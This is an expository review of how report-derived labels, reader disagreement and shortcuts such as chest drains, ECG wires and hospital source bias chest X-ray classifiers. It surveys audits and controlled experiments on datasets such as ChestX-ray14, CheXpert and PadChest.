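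The collections also label uncertain diagnoses differently. Suppose a radiologist lists pneumonia as one of several possible explanations for a shadow. The ChestX-ray14 software discards uncertain mentions, so the image counts as negative for pneumonia. CheXpert marks it as uncertain. In PadChest, the physicians working with Bustos and colleagues labelled every diagnosis on such a list, so the image counts as positive. A network trained on one collection and tested on another will therefore make some apparent errors that are only differences in labelling convention.

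Irvin and colleagues compared several ways of training on uncertain labels, using 200 X-ray studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.81 for counting them as negative. For consolidation, counting them as positive gave a lower AUROC, 0.90 against 0.93. The confidence intervals overlap, but the pattern would make sense if patients whose reports mention possible atelectasis usually have it, while those whose reports mention possible consolidation often don't.

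It is still common to treat a missing label as negative. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how one radiologist matched PadChest's long list of labels to the 30 categories of their competition. The organisers then set every category without a match to negative. An image whose only abnormality lies outside the 30 categories is therefore labelled negative for all of them, and they warn against reading that as a normal X-ray.

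### What radiologists leave out of reports

Even software that read every report perfectly would produce some wrong labels, because radiologists write reports to answer the treating doctor's question, not to list everything in the image. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, points out that radiologists often omit findings that the doctor already knows about or that are irrelevant to the question. In the extreme case, the radiologist writes only that nothing has changed since the previous X-ray, and a patient with a large, known effusion can get a row of negative labels.

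PadChest uses the label "unchanged" for sentences in which the radiologist reports no change since an earlier X-ray. Bustos and colleagues tell users to replace this label with the labels from the patient's earlier X-ray, or to delete it if there is no earlier X-ray.

Asking radiologists directly for a label doesn't fully solve the problem. Oakden-Rayner also relabelled 714 cases from MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays that Stanford radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. The Stanford radiologists had marked 92% of the cases with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team suggested privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. If so, older patients needed more visible disease to be marked abnormal, and the radiologists introduced an age bias into the labels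 without any software involved. MURA does not give patients' ages, so Oakden-Rayner could not test this.

A report can also reflect information that is missing from the image. One report usually covers a whole examination, which may include a frontal and a side view. If a small effusion is visible only in the side view, the frontal image still gets a positive label. A radiologist who knows the patient has a fever may also be more likely to write "pneumonia".

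### What the audits found

Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label and judged only whether that label applied. The labels had no written definitions, so the audit used two standards. The permissive standard accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, and the clinical standard was closer to what a radiologist would report. Wang and colleagues had published much higher figures for their software than the audit found, but they had measured them against reports from another collection.

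| Label in ChestX-ray14 | Precision against reports (Wang and colleagues) | Precision against images, permissive | Precision against images, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not measured | 14% | 10% |

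The emphysema result arose because the software matched the word "emphysema" without distinguishing between two conditions. The word usually means damaged air sacs in the lung, but 86% of the images with this label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin.

Of the images labeled positive for pneumothorax, 80% contained a chest drain, and these often showed no other sign of the condition. The label looks like the best of the set overall, but its precision among images without a drain was 60%. Oakden-Rayner questions whether a network could learn anything from such labels other than the appearance of chest drains.

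Each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points because it is based on 50 images. One radiologist read all the images, and the files had so few shades of grey that the heart often appeared solid white and hid anything behind it. The audit also sampled images by their positive labels, so it could not measure how many findings the labels miss. This matters most for rare findings. The hernia label had a precision of 94%, but Oakden-Rayner noticed many unlabelled hernias in other images. If 0.5% of the images without the label showed a hernia, they would outnumber the 227 labelled ones by more than two to one.

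Zhang and colleagues asked whether label quality differs between patient groups. Without seeing the X-rays, a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. Only 64.1% of the reports described no finding. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or their combinations, but it did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

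Classifiers also did worst on the oldest patients, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be partly responsible. But older patients tend to have several conditions at once, which makes their reports harder to label and probably their X-rays harder to read, so the correlation doesn't show that the labels are responsible. The result for sex and ethnicity is only partly reassuring, because with 200 reports in each subgroup, a difference of less than about nine percentage points between two subgroups would probably not have been statistically significant. The radiologist also worked only from the reports' text, so the study could not detect whether radiologists describe some groups' X-rays less fully than others'.

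Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists look at 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels, and record whether they agreed with the label. Overall agreement was between 49% and 59%, depending on the radiologist and the dataset.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, first and second radiologist | CheXpert, first and second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
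| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

The sample gave each label equal weight, and each percentage rests on 20 images, so these overall figures do not show that half of all labels in the two collections are wrong. The lung cancer result also partly reflects the researchers' choice of label. Neither dataset has a lung cancer label, so they used "lung lesion", which can be benign. The pneumonia and pneumothorax results are harder to attribute to the study's design.

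Oakden-Rayner disagrees with Rafferty and Rajan about where most of the errors come from. Oakden-Rayner argued that the software had extracted the reports accurately but the reports themselves were incomplete, so better software would not help. Rafferty and Rajan went back to the reports whenever a radiologist had rejected a label. In CheXpert, 64 of the 70 reports supported the radiologist over the label. In MIMIC-CXR, 61 of 71 did (or 61 of 74, since the published categories don't add up). They concluded that extraction is a major source of error.

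For these two collections, Rafferty and Rajan have the better evidence, because Oakden-Rayner could not see the ChestX-ray14 reports and relied on an accuracy figure for a different hospital's reports. Zhang and colleagues found 36% of the "no finding" labels to be wrong from the text alone, which supports the same conclusion. But looking only at rejected labels is a poor way to find omissions. If a radiologist left an effusion out of the report and the software correctly recorded none, the missing label would appear in the audit only if the image happened to be in the sample and the reader remarked on it.

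*VisualCheXbert* (2021) separates the two sources of error. One radiologist labelled the reports without seeing any images, and five others labelled the images by majority vote. Any difference between the software's labels and the first radiologist's is an extraction error, while a difference between the first radiologist's labels and the panel's comes from the report or from the readers.

### How much radiologists disagree with each other

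The two radiologists working with Rafferty and Rajan disagreed with each other about the label on a fifth of the images. Usually one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding. Audits use the auditor's reading as the correct answer, so some apparent labelling errors are ordinary variation between readers.

In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022) had six Danish radiologists label the same 100 chest X-rays twice, at least three weeks apart. Agreement among the six, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.40 for atelectasis to 0.99. One radiologist marked atelectasis in 50 of the X-rays, while the other five each marked it in 9 to 25. The radiologists were also inconsistent between their own two rounds. For shadows that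 might be infection, one radiologist's kappa between rounds was only 0.26.

A high kappa can be misleading when a label is rare. The two least experienced radiologists scored 0.96 on "infectious infiltrate", a shadow caused by infection, because they hardly ever used the label, and they did not agree on a single positive case. The two most experienced radiologists used it in 13 to 30 X-rays each and scored 0.24. The less experienced pair had often seen the same shadows but labelled them "decreased translucency", a vaguer term for any area that looks too white. They applied that label to between 31 and 51 X-rays, and the most experienced pair never used it. When Li and colleagues merged the specific labels into broader ones, agreement on positive cases rose.

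*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) also shows disagreement about names. General radiologists detected 50% of the masses and 57% of the nodules, which are smaller lesions, that a panel of three chest specialists had identified. The figure rose to 67% when the researchers accepted either term for either finding, because the radiologists had often seen the lesion but chosen the other term.

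Two people agree more easily when reading the same report than when reading the same image. In *TieNet* (2018), two radiologists labelled 900 ChestX-ray14 reports, after practising on 30 to align their criteria, and reached a kappa of 0.84. The comparison is rough because the studies use different versions of kappa, but it suggests why report-derived labels can look reliable when researchers check them only against reports.

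The problem is more serious when different annotators label different parts of a dataset. *Prevention is better than cure* (Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2023) examined the 15,000 Vietnamese chest X-rays in the training set of the VinBigData competition. Each image was labelled by three of 17 radiologists. But the same three radiologists made 95% of the annotations of findings, and they agreed completely on only 46% of their images. Seven others agreed on everything because they found almost nothing abnormal.

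A network trained on these images learns to report largely what those three radiologists thought worth marking. Hryniewska and colleagues blame unclear instructions. Some readers marked an enlarged aorta in an old patient while others considered it normal at that age, and the label "lung opacity" overlapped with six others. Most images read by the seven radiologists who found almost nothing also lacked the patient's age, so these images may come from a separate source. A network that can recognise that source could use it to predict "no finding" without relying on signs of disease.

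### Relabelling and what it costs

Correcting labels is the oldest remedy that clinicians and engineers have worked on together, but in the best-known early example, software alone corrected the training labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues first trained several networks on the original ChestX-ray14 labels and averaged their predictions. They then marked a finding as positive if either the original label or the averaged prediction was positive, and trained new networks on these labels. The new labels improved performance on 11 findings and worsened it on three.

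This rule can only add positive labels, so it can't remove a false positive. The final system, CheXNeXt, had an AUROC of 0.70 for emphysema, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that emphysema is hard for a network to detect because it changes both lungs evenly. A more obvious explanation, based on Oakden-Rayner's audit, is that most of the training images labeled emphysema showed a different condition.

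For the CheXNeXt test set, three specialists independently labelled 420 images, and the majority decided each label. The nine radiologists compared with CheXNeXt took four hours on average to read the same images, or 34 seconds each. At that speed, a panel of three would need a combined total of about 3,200 hours to label all of ChestX-ray14, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Research teams have therefore mostly used panels for small test sets. Irvin and colleagues used three radiologists for 200 validation studies and five for 500 test studies. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two radiologists reread 565 images from a screening trial, and the original label counted as a third vote.

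A clean test set does nothing for the training labels, but it can expose a network that has learned their errors.

Audits need fewer readings if the most senior radiologist reviews only the images on which others disagree. For part of their test set, Dong and colleagues had two radiologists look for six rare findings in 159 candidate images from the NIH. Both saw a finding in 30 images, and only one did in another 53. A third radiologist, with 21 years of experience, reviewed those 53 and confirmed 49. This took 371 readings, compared with 477 if all three had read every image. A rule requiring the first two to agree would have discarded 49 of the 79 images that ended up in the set. However, the third radiologist saw only disputed images, and may have been readier to confirm a finding if aware of that.

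Software can also rank labels for an expert to check, starting with those that differ most from a classifier's predictions. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and a radiologist has time to check 1,000. A random sample would contain about 100 of the errors. If the ranking places 400 of them among the first 1,000, the same work corrects four times as many. But this works only for errors that the classifier has not learned. A network trained on the ChestX-ray14 emphysema labels may reproduce the wrong ones with high confidence, which would put them at the bottom of the list. The same can happen with errors concentrated in one patient group, if the network can distinguish that group. Some of the labels to be checked should therefore be chosen at random.

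Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough recent effort in *PadChest-GR*. They selected 4,000 abnormal X-ray studies from the part of PadChest that physicians had labelled by hand. GPT-4 split each Spanish report into sentences with one finding each and translated them into English. Fourteen radiologists, nine of them senior, then worked in two stages.

In the first stage, two radiologists independently checked the image, the report and the extracted list of findings, and both had to accept the study. The 989 cases they disagreed on went to three senior radiologists, at least two of whom had to approve. In the second stage, two radiologists drew boxes around each finding. Where both drew boxes, the typical overlap was only 0.53 (the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover). Fixed rules determined which version was kept, for example by preferring a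 senior radiologist's, and the remaining 7% were settled at random.

The final set has 3,099 abnormal studies with checked findings and locations, plus 1,456 normal ones. About 900 of the original 4,000 studies were excluded, including those with poor images, incomplete lists of findings, or findings that needed a side view. The remaining studies are cleaner but probably also easier than a hospital's usual cases. The radiologists could see the original reports, so their agreement with them is weaker evidence than an independent reading would be. The team chose the normal studies afterwards using their existing labels, which came from reports.

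Language models can improve training labels on a larger scale. Smit and colleagues trained one on the output of a rule-based program and then on a small set of expert-labelled reports. The model extracted labels significantly better than the best rule-based program and required far less expert time than labelling a whole archive. A model that takes account of the whole sentence should be less likely to mislabel a phrase such as "no consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Yet in 2026 Dong and colleagues still trained on PadChest's existing labels without reprocessing the reports. Zhang and colleagues note that this approach corrects extraction errors but leaves any bias in the radiologists' own reports.

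### Agreement between radiologists and actual disease

Several radiologists can agree on a label that is wrong. When an expert working with Hryniewska and colleagues checked ten "no finding" images from each of the 17 annotators, 32 of the 170 showed an abnormality that the annotators should have marked. In one image that three radiologists had labeled as having no findings, the heart was on the wrong side of the chest.

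A panel that sees only the X-ray can't establish some diagnoses. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists had no CT scans, laboratory results or tissue samples to settle a case. Bustos and colleagues cite evidence that diagnosing pneumonia from symptoms and a chest X-ray produces up to 30% false positives and misses up to 30% of cases. They therefore list diagnoses such as pneumonia separately from findings that a radiologist can assert from the image alone, such as a fracture or pneumothorax. Coelho de Castro and colleagues left the diagnoses out of their dataset.

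Oakden-Rayner argues that labels based only on the image may be better for training, because the image is the network's only input. This is reasonable for a classifier that reports shadows, but less so for one that reports pneumonia. A doctor will take "pneumonia" as a statement about the patient, so the label should come from the patient's later tests and treatment.

To check for bias without relying on radiologists' judgement, Zhang and colleagues linked MIMIC-CXR to hospital records and compared a "no finding" classifier's predictions with whether patients survived and how long they stayed in hospital. Among patients with the same predicted probability of "no finding", those whose recorded ethnicity was "other" died more often, and older and younger patients differed considerably in how often they had long stays. Neither result proves that the labels are biased. Hospitals may, for example,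 keep older patients longer for other reasons.

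## Experiments that isolate one source of bias

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to see what a trained network has learned. In the first, they change one property of the training images, such as the share of women, retrain the network and compare the errors. In the second, they leave the network unchanged and compare its errors on test images that differ in what else they show, such as pneumothoraces with and without a chest drain.

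Retraining gives better evidence of a cause than a split does, because the researchers decide what differs between the two networks, while the patients compared in a split may differ in several ways at once. Results from either design apply to one dataset and don't show how often the same error would occur in a hospital, where the association may be weaker than in the experiment, or absent.

### Findings that occur together

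The clearest split by co-occurrence comes from CT. Tushar, D'Anniballe and colleagues (2022), in *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models*, trained networks on 5,044 CT scans to recognise nodules, emphysema, atelectasis and effusion. Rule-based software took the labels from the reports, but the 771 test scans had manually checked labels. When a nodule was the only disease in the scan, the AUROC for nodules was below 0.65. When the patient also had emphysema, it was above 0.80. (The abstract that Tushar and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has "< 0.80", apparently a misprint.)

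The network probably treats emphysema as evidence of a nodule, since emphysema doesn't make a nodule easier to see. That would be reasonable, because smoking causes both emphysema and lung cancer. But splitting the nodule cases by emphysema can make a network look much better at finding nodules than it is. Suppose a network detects emphysema perfectly but can't detect nodules at all, and 20% of the scans without a nodule show emphysema. Measured against those nodule-free scans, its AUROC is 0.90 for nodules with emphysema and 0.40 for nodules without it. Comparing emphysema patients who have a nodule with those who don't would give 0.50 and expose the problem. Tushar and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their result shows that emphysema affects the nodule score, but it doesn't show how well the network detects nodules.

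The paper is also unclear about which network produced the result. Its abstract attributes the figures to a network trained on nodules alone, but its graph of the same comparison is for the multi-label network. The single-disease networks did better than the multi-label one on nodules and atelectasis and about equally well on the other two diseases. Tushar and colleagues warn that these results are not a reason to prefer the single-disease networks. A network trained to distinguish scans with nodules from scans with no apparent disease can succeed by recognising other diseases that often accompany nodules, most of which are larger and easier to see.

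Harkness (2025), in *From Shortcut Learning to Explainable Prediction*, similarly argues from COVID-19 X-rays that single-disease training risks bias and that multi-label training mitigates it. The CT study supports the first claim better than the second, because the multi-label network also detected atelectasis better when an effusion was present. Tushar and colleagues consider this a benefit, and it makes medical sense because fluid around the lung can compress it, but the network is still worse at detecting atelectasis in patients without an effusion.

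Another approach is to count which findings a network predicts together. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) did this for six labels in a study of lung masking, using 10,486 images from ChestX-ray14. Pairs that were more common in the dataset also tended to be more common in the predictions (Spearman rank correlation 0.89, p = 0.005). They concluded that the models generally reflect the dataset's multi-label structure.

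That correlation is not evidence of bias, because a perfect classifier would predict exactly the labels of the test images and so reproduce their co-occurrence. A high correlation doesn't rule out bias either. Spearman's measure uses only the ranking of the pairs by frequency, so a network that predicted every pair twice as often as it occurs would still score 1. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because five of the 15 pairs combine a disease with "no finding" and should never occur. A more informative test would check whether the network reports a nodule more often in images that show a mass but no nodule than in images that show neither.

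In their main experiment, Miao and colleagues blacked out everything beyond a narrow margin around the lungs before training, and the average AUROC of their better network fell only from 0.794 to 0.786. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, cite an earlier experiment in which networks still classified chest X-rays well with the lungs hidden. Apparently either part of the image contains enough information for a good score, so a network's success with one part hidden is weak evidence of which part it uses when it has both.

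### Diseases left out of training

No list of findings is complete, so a network will be used on images of diseases it never learned. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) simulated this by withholding six diseases, including pneumothorax and fracture, during training on CheXpert. They trained one network on all the images but without the labels for those six diseases, and another only on images that showed none of them. Both networks still learned "no disease", consolidation, effusion and enlarged heart, while a control network learned all ten labels. The team tested the networks on CheXpert's 500 radiologist-labelled studies.

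| Training data | AUROC for disease against no disease, where only left-out diseases are present | AUROC for enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| All images, all ten labels | 0.957 | 0.863 |
| All images, six diseases unlabelled | 0.957 | 0.909 |
| Images with the six diseases removed | 0.937 | 0.886 |

Removing only the labels did not worsen the result in the first column. The network still trained on images from patients with a pneumothorax, and their "no disease" label was still negative, so it could learn that such images were abnormal without learning which disease they showed. Removing the images did make it worse at separating these patients from healthy ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that networks tend to report an unfamiliar disease as "no disease". That is a danger, but with an AUROC of 0.937 the network still usually ranked these patients as more abnormal than healthy ones, and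 how many it would miss depends on the threshold.

The second column is more relevant to co-occurrence. The first two networks were trained on the same images, and the one with fewer labels was significantly better at detecting an enlarged heart. So the labels for other diseases must have made the control network worse at this task. Shi and colleagues suggest that the different findings pulled the shared encoder in conflicting directions during training. Reliance on co-occurring diseases might also explain the result, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The third network's result is harder to interpret because removing images also reduced its training data.

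### Chest drains

The audit of ChestX-ray14 found that most images labelled pneumothorax contain a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured how this affects a network trained on that collection. A radiologist reviewed the network's wrong predictions, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a difference that is not visible in the overall figure of 0.87.

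This way of finding a subset depends on someone noticing a pattern in the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the subsets in advance. A radiologist had sorted hip fractures by type and visibility, and a network that detected 98% of the fractures overall detected only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. An advance list can include only the subsets its author thinks of, and it requires a lot of labelling.

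Their third method automatically grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's encoder output and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. The same method found nothing useful in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason such grouping can fail. Training pushes a network to discard variation irrelevant to the labels, so the property behind the errors may be missing from the encoder output.

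The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may also arise because images without drains are harder to classify, since doctors often drain a large pneumothorax but leave a small one to heal by itself. To test whether the network relies on drains, researchers can look at patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, for example because the drain removes fluid. If the network does rely on drains, it should give these patients higher pneumothorax scores than other patients without a pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in CheXpert, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports the same for a newer model on ChestX-ray14.

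MedCLIP and similar models learn from X-rays paired with their reports, then classify an image by comparing it with short phrases. Sourget and colleagues tested six such models on pneumothorax. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on prevalence-corrected AUPRC when the patients with pneumothorax had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance on pneumothorax in another collection, so it had little performance to lose. Sourget and colleagues used a network to detect drains in the images without pneumothorax, because no human had recorded them.

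Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, controlled how strongly drains and pneumothorax go together in training, which none of these splits does. They chose training images from CheXpert so that 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without pneumothorax had none. CheXpert doesn't record chest drains, so they trained a network on a small annotated subset to detect them and kept only the images it classified with high confidence. The 100 test images were evenly divided among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax.

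The trained network scored almost perfectly when the patients with pneumothorax had drains and the others did not. When only the patients without pneumothorax had drains, its AUROC was 0.23, meaning that if one patient with pneumothorax was paired with one without, the network ranked the patient without it higher 77% of the time.

| | AUROC where drains fit the training pattern | AUROC where they contradict it |
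|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| The same network, recalibrated separately with and without drains | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ideal classifier (rough calculation) | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The recalibration works much like the prevalence correction described earlier, adjusting the probabilities as if pneumothorax were equally common in patients with and without a drain. It requires knowing which patients have a drain, but it doesn't change the encoder. Since it raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73, the encoder must have retained some signs of the disease itself, which the drain had outweighed.

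The last row compares a real network with the theory. With these training proportions, a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by nine. If the evidence in the rest of the image is normally distributed and gives an AUROC of 0.73 by itself, an ideal classifier would score about 0.99 on cases that match the training pattern and 0.12 on reversed cases. The network therefore seems to have relied on drains no more than the training data justified, and perhaps less. Its poor result on reversed cases is to be expected from a network that learned those data well.

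The association between chest drains and pneumothorax is probably weaker in practice. In the CheXpert sample that Olesen and colleagues used, the odds of pneumothorax were about three times as high with a drain as without one in men, and about six times as high in women. Even that association may not be typical of emergency departments, where patients arriving with a new pneumothorax do not have a drain yet. None of these experiments measured how many such patients a hospital sees.

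### Why a network can do better on one sex

Classifiers often perform differently on men and women, and an obvious possible cause is the proportion of each in the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, tested this by training multi-label networks on sets of images from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They kept the total number of images constant and gave the male and female sets the same number of cases of each disease, so that a network trained on women would not do worse on men only because it had seen fewer examples of some disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and checked the result with three types of network.

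Networks trained on only one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with balanced training. With balanced training, neither sex did significantly worse than when the training set contained only that sex. Replacing half the women in an all-female training set with men therefore didn't measurably worsen results for women, but replacing three quarters of them did. Because the total size was fixed, the share of women and their number always changed together. The experiment can't show whether adding men to a dataset would worsen results for women if the number of women stayed the same.

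Balancing the training data doesn't remove every gap, though. In ChestX-ray14, networks detected pneumothorax better in men than in women even after training on women alone. One proposed explanation was that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lungs. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting off the lower two fifths of every X-ray and retraining the networks. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. The cut also removes the lower parts of the lungs, so this test alone can't settle whether breast tissue causes the gap.

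Weng and colleagues' comparison between collections is more convincing. They used only one image per patient, because some patients in ChestX-ray14 have as many as 184, and trained a separate network for each disease. In CheXpert, the pneumothorax gap reversed, and the network performed better on women. When they tested each network on the other collection, a large gap appeared only on ChestX-ray14's test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. Anatomy should have had much the same effect in both collections, so they concluded that something about the datasets caused the gap, though they couldn't identify it.

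Olesen and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, found a likely answer. They grouped test images by the network's own features, separately for patients with and without pneumothorax, and ranked the groups by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The best and worst groups differed in how many images had chest drains, so the team compared how often men and women had drains. Radiologists and non-experts had labeled the drains in earlier projects.

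| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain | Expected effect if the network relies on drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% | Better results for men |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% | Almost none |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% | Worse results for men |

In ChestX-ray14, a larger share of men than women with pneumothorax have a chest drain, which makes the condition easy to detect. In CheXpert, drains are more common in men than women among patients without pneumothorax, where they are misleading. This fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues observed. Olesen and colleagues then chose CheXpert test images so that drains were equally common in men and women. The sex gap, which had been highly significant (p < 0.001), was no longer significant in the balanced test (p > 0.1).

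Olesen and colleagues conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap, which seems right, although a non-significant difference may still be a real one. They also note that the best and worst groups differed in which other diseases the patients had. The drain labels are another weak point. Fewer than half of the pneumothorax images from ChestX-ray14 had a drain in this study, compared with 80% in the test set that a radiologist labelled for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The two studies used different images, but Olesen and colleagues see the discrepancy in drain rates as a reason for caution.

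Olesen and colleagues repeated the search for atelectasis and found a shortcut not described before. The best and worst groups seemed to differ in how many images showed ECG wires, the leads taped to the chest to monitor the heart. To check, the researchers, who were not experts, labelled 100 random images from each group. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. This pattern would fit a network that treats wires as a sign of atelectasis, perhaps because monitored patients spend more time lying down. The researchers suggest that wires may also explain the sex gap for atelectasis, but they report no balanced test like the one for drains.

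Researchers can guard against some of these effects when they choose test images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same mix of findings and of positive and negative labels for every patient group, so a gap can't arise just because one group has more cases of a difficult disease. This matching wouldn't have removed the gap caused by drains unless drains were one of the findings.

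### Networks that recognise the hospital

In *Demonstrating the Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics* (2022), Gautam, Höhne and colleagues varied the association between pneumonia and the hospital an image came from. They combined images from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert into 11 training sets, each with equal numbers of images with and without pneumonia. In the first set, all the pneumonia images came from CheXpert and all the others from ChestX-ray14. Each later set took another 10% of its pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14, until the sources were fully reversed.

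The researchers tested every network in three ways. In the first test, all the pneumonia images came from ChestX-ray14 and all the others from CheXpert. The second test reversed this. A network that recognised only the hospital would get 100% on one of these tests and 0% on the other. The third test used equal numbers from both hospitals, so knowing the hospital was no help. At the extremes of the training range, the networks had learned to detect the hospital, and scored almost exactly 100%, 0% and 50% on the three tests.

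Even with balanced training, accuracy on the third test was only 64%. Pneumonia is hard to see and its labels are poor, so a network can predict much better by using the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue. When Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment with an easier task, telling normal from abnormal X-rays, accuracy after balanced training reached 73%. The effect of imbalance was weaker, but it still appeared at every level of imbalance they tried.

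They also used a type of network that shows which parts of its training images it compares a new image with. When 60% of the pneumonia images came from one hospital and 40% from the other, the network had already begun to use the text printed on the X-rays. Erasing the text would probably not be enough, since even a tiny patch of an X-ray can reveal its source. Balancing the images between hospitals didn't remove other shortcuts, and one of the resulting network's reference patches for "no pneumonia" showed a chest tube.

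The most extreme training sets are unlike most real collections, though networks for COVID-19 have been trained on data in which each source supplied only one class. Comparing the odds of pneumonia at each source shows how the experiment relates to ordinary pooled data. At a 60/40 split, the mildest in the experiment, the odds in one hospital's images are 2.25 times those in the other's. The ratio for the frontal images of CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 is about 1.9, so combining the two would create a slightly milder imbalance. For MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 the ratio is 5.5, equivalent to a split of about 70/30.

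In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues studied these natural differences by training networks on images from one of four hospitals and then adding images from a second. They did this for nine labels and every ordered pair of hospitals, which gave 108 comparisons. They divided the test images into four groups, ill and healthy patients from each of the two hospitals, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though the test included images from that hospital.

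In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the network was using the shortcut. Accuracy for pneumonia often fell with more data, while accuracy for enlarged hearts, which are easier to recognise, almost always rose. Accuracy generally fell further when the added hospital had fewer cases of the disease. Some of this may have a simpler cause. A network trained on fewer positive images will report the disease less often at every hospital, so its accuracy in the ill groups will fall even if it can't recognise the hospital.

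Compton and colleagues then discarded images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals. This improved 45 of the 47 harmed cases, but the two-hospital network then beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing worsened 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had originally helped, probably because it threw away data. All of these networks predicted one label at a time. Balancing a multi-label dataset would be harder, because discarding images to equalise the prevalence of pneumonia also changes the prevalence of the conditions that occur with it.

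If a network used at a single hospital recognises the hospital and shifts all its predicted probabilities in the same direction, the number of patients above the threshold changes but their ranking does not. The ranking becomes less accurate when the hospital has several X-ray machines and sends sicker patients to one of them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* splits PadChest, a dataset from a single hospital, by machine. One machine had only four images with pneumothorax, too few for a reliable result. Its X-rays also had a letter "R" in the corner, which the network could use as another shortcut.

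## Tests at other hospitals and on other scanners

Researchers usually test a classifier on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. When they test it on another hospital's images, accuracy tends to fall, slightly in some studies and almost to the level of guessing in others. Choosing a new threshold is enough to fix this if all the scores have shifted but the classifier still ranks ill patients above healthy ones, but it can't correct a ranking that has got worse.

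### What differs between hospitals

The look of an X-ray depends on the detector, the exposure and the manufacturer's software, which adjusts contrast and sharpness before anyone sees the image. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), a radiology resident named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-ray data, because each manufacturer's processing gives the images a different texture. Pretrained models keep this information in their encoder outputs. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier that received only those outputs identified the manufacturer correctly, out of 15, for 86% of chest X-rays, and the institution, out of 37, for 47%. Always guessing the most common manufacturer or institution would have scored 32% and 20%, respectively.

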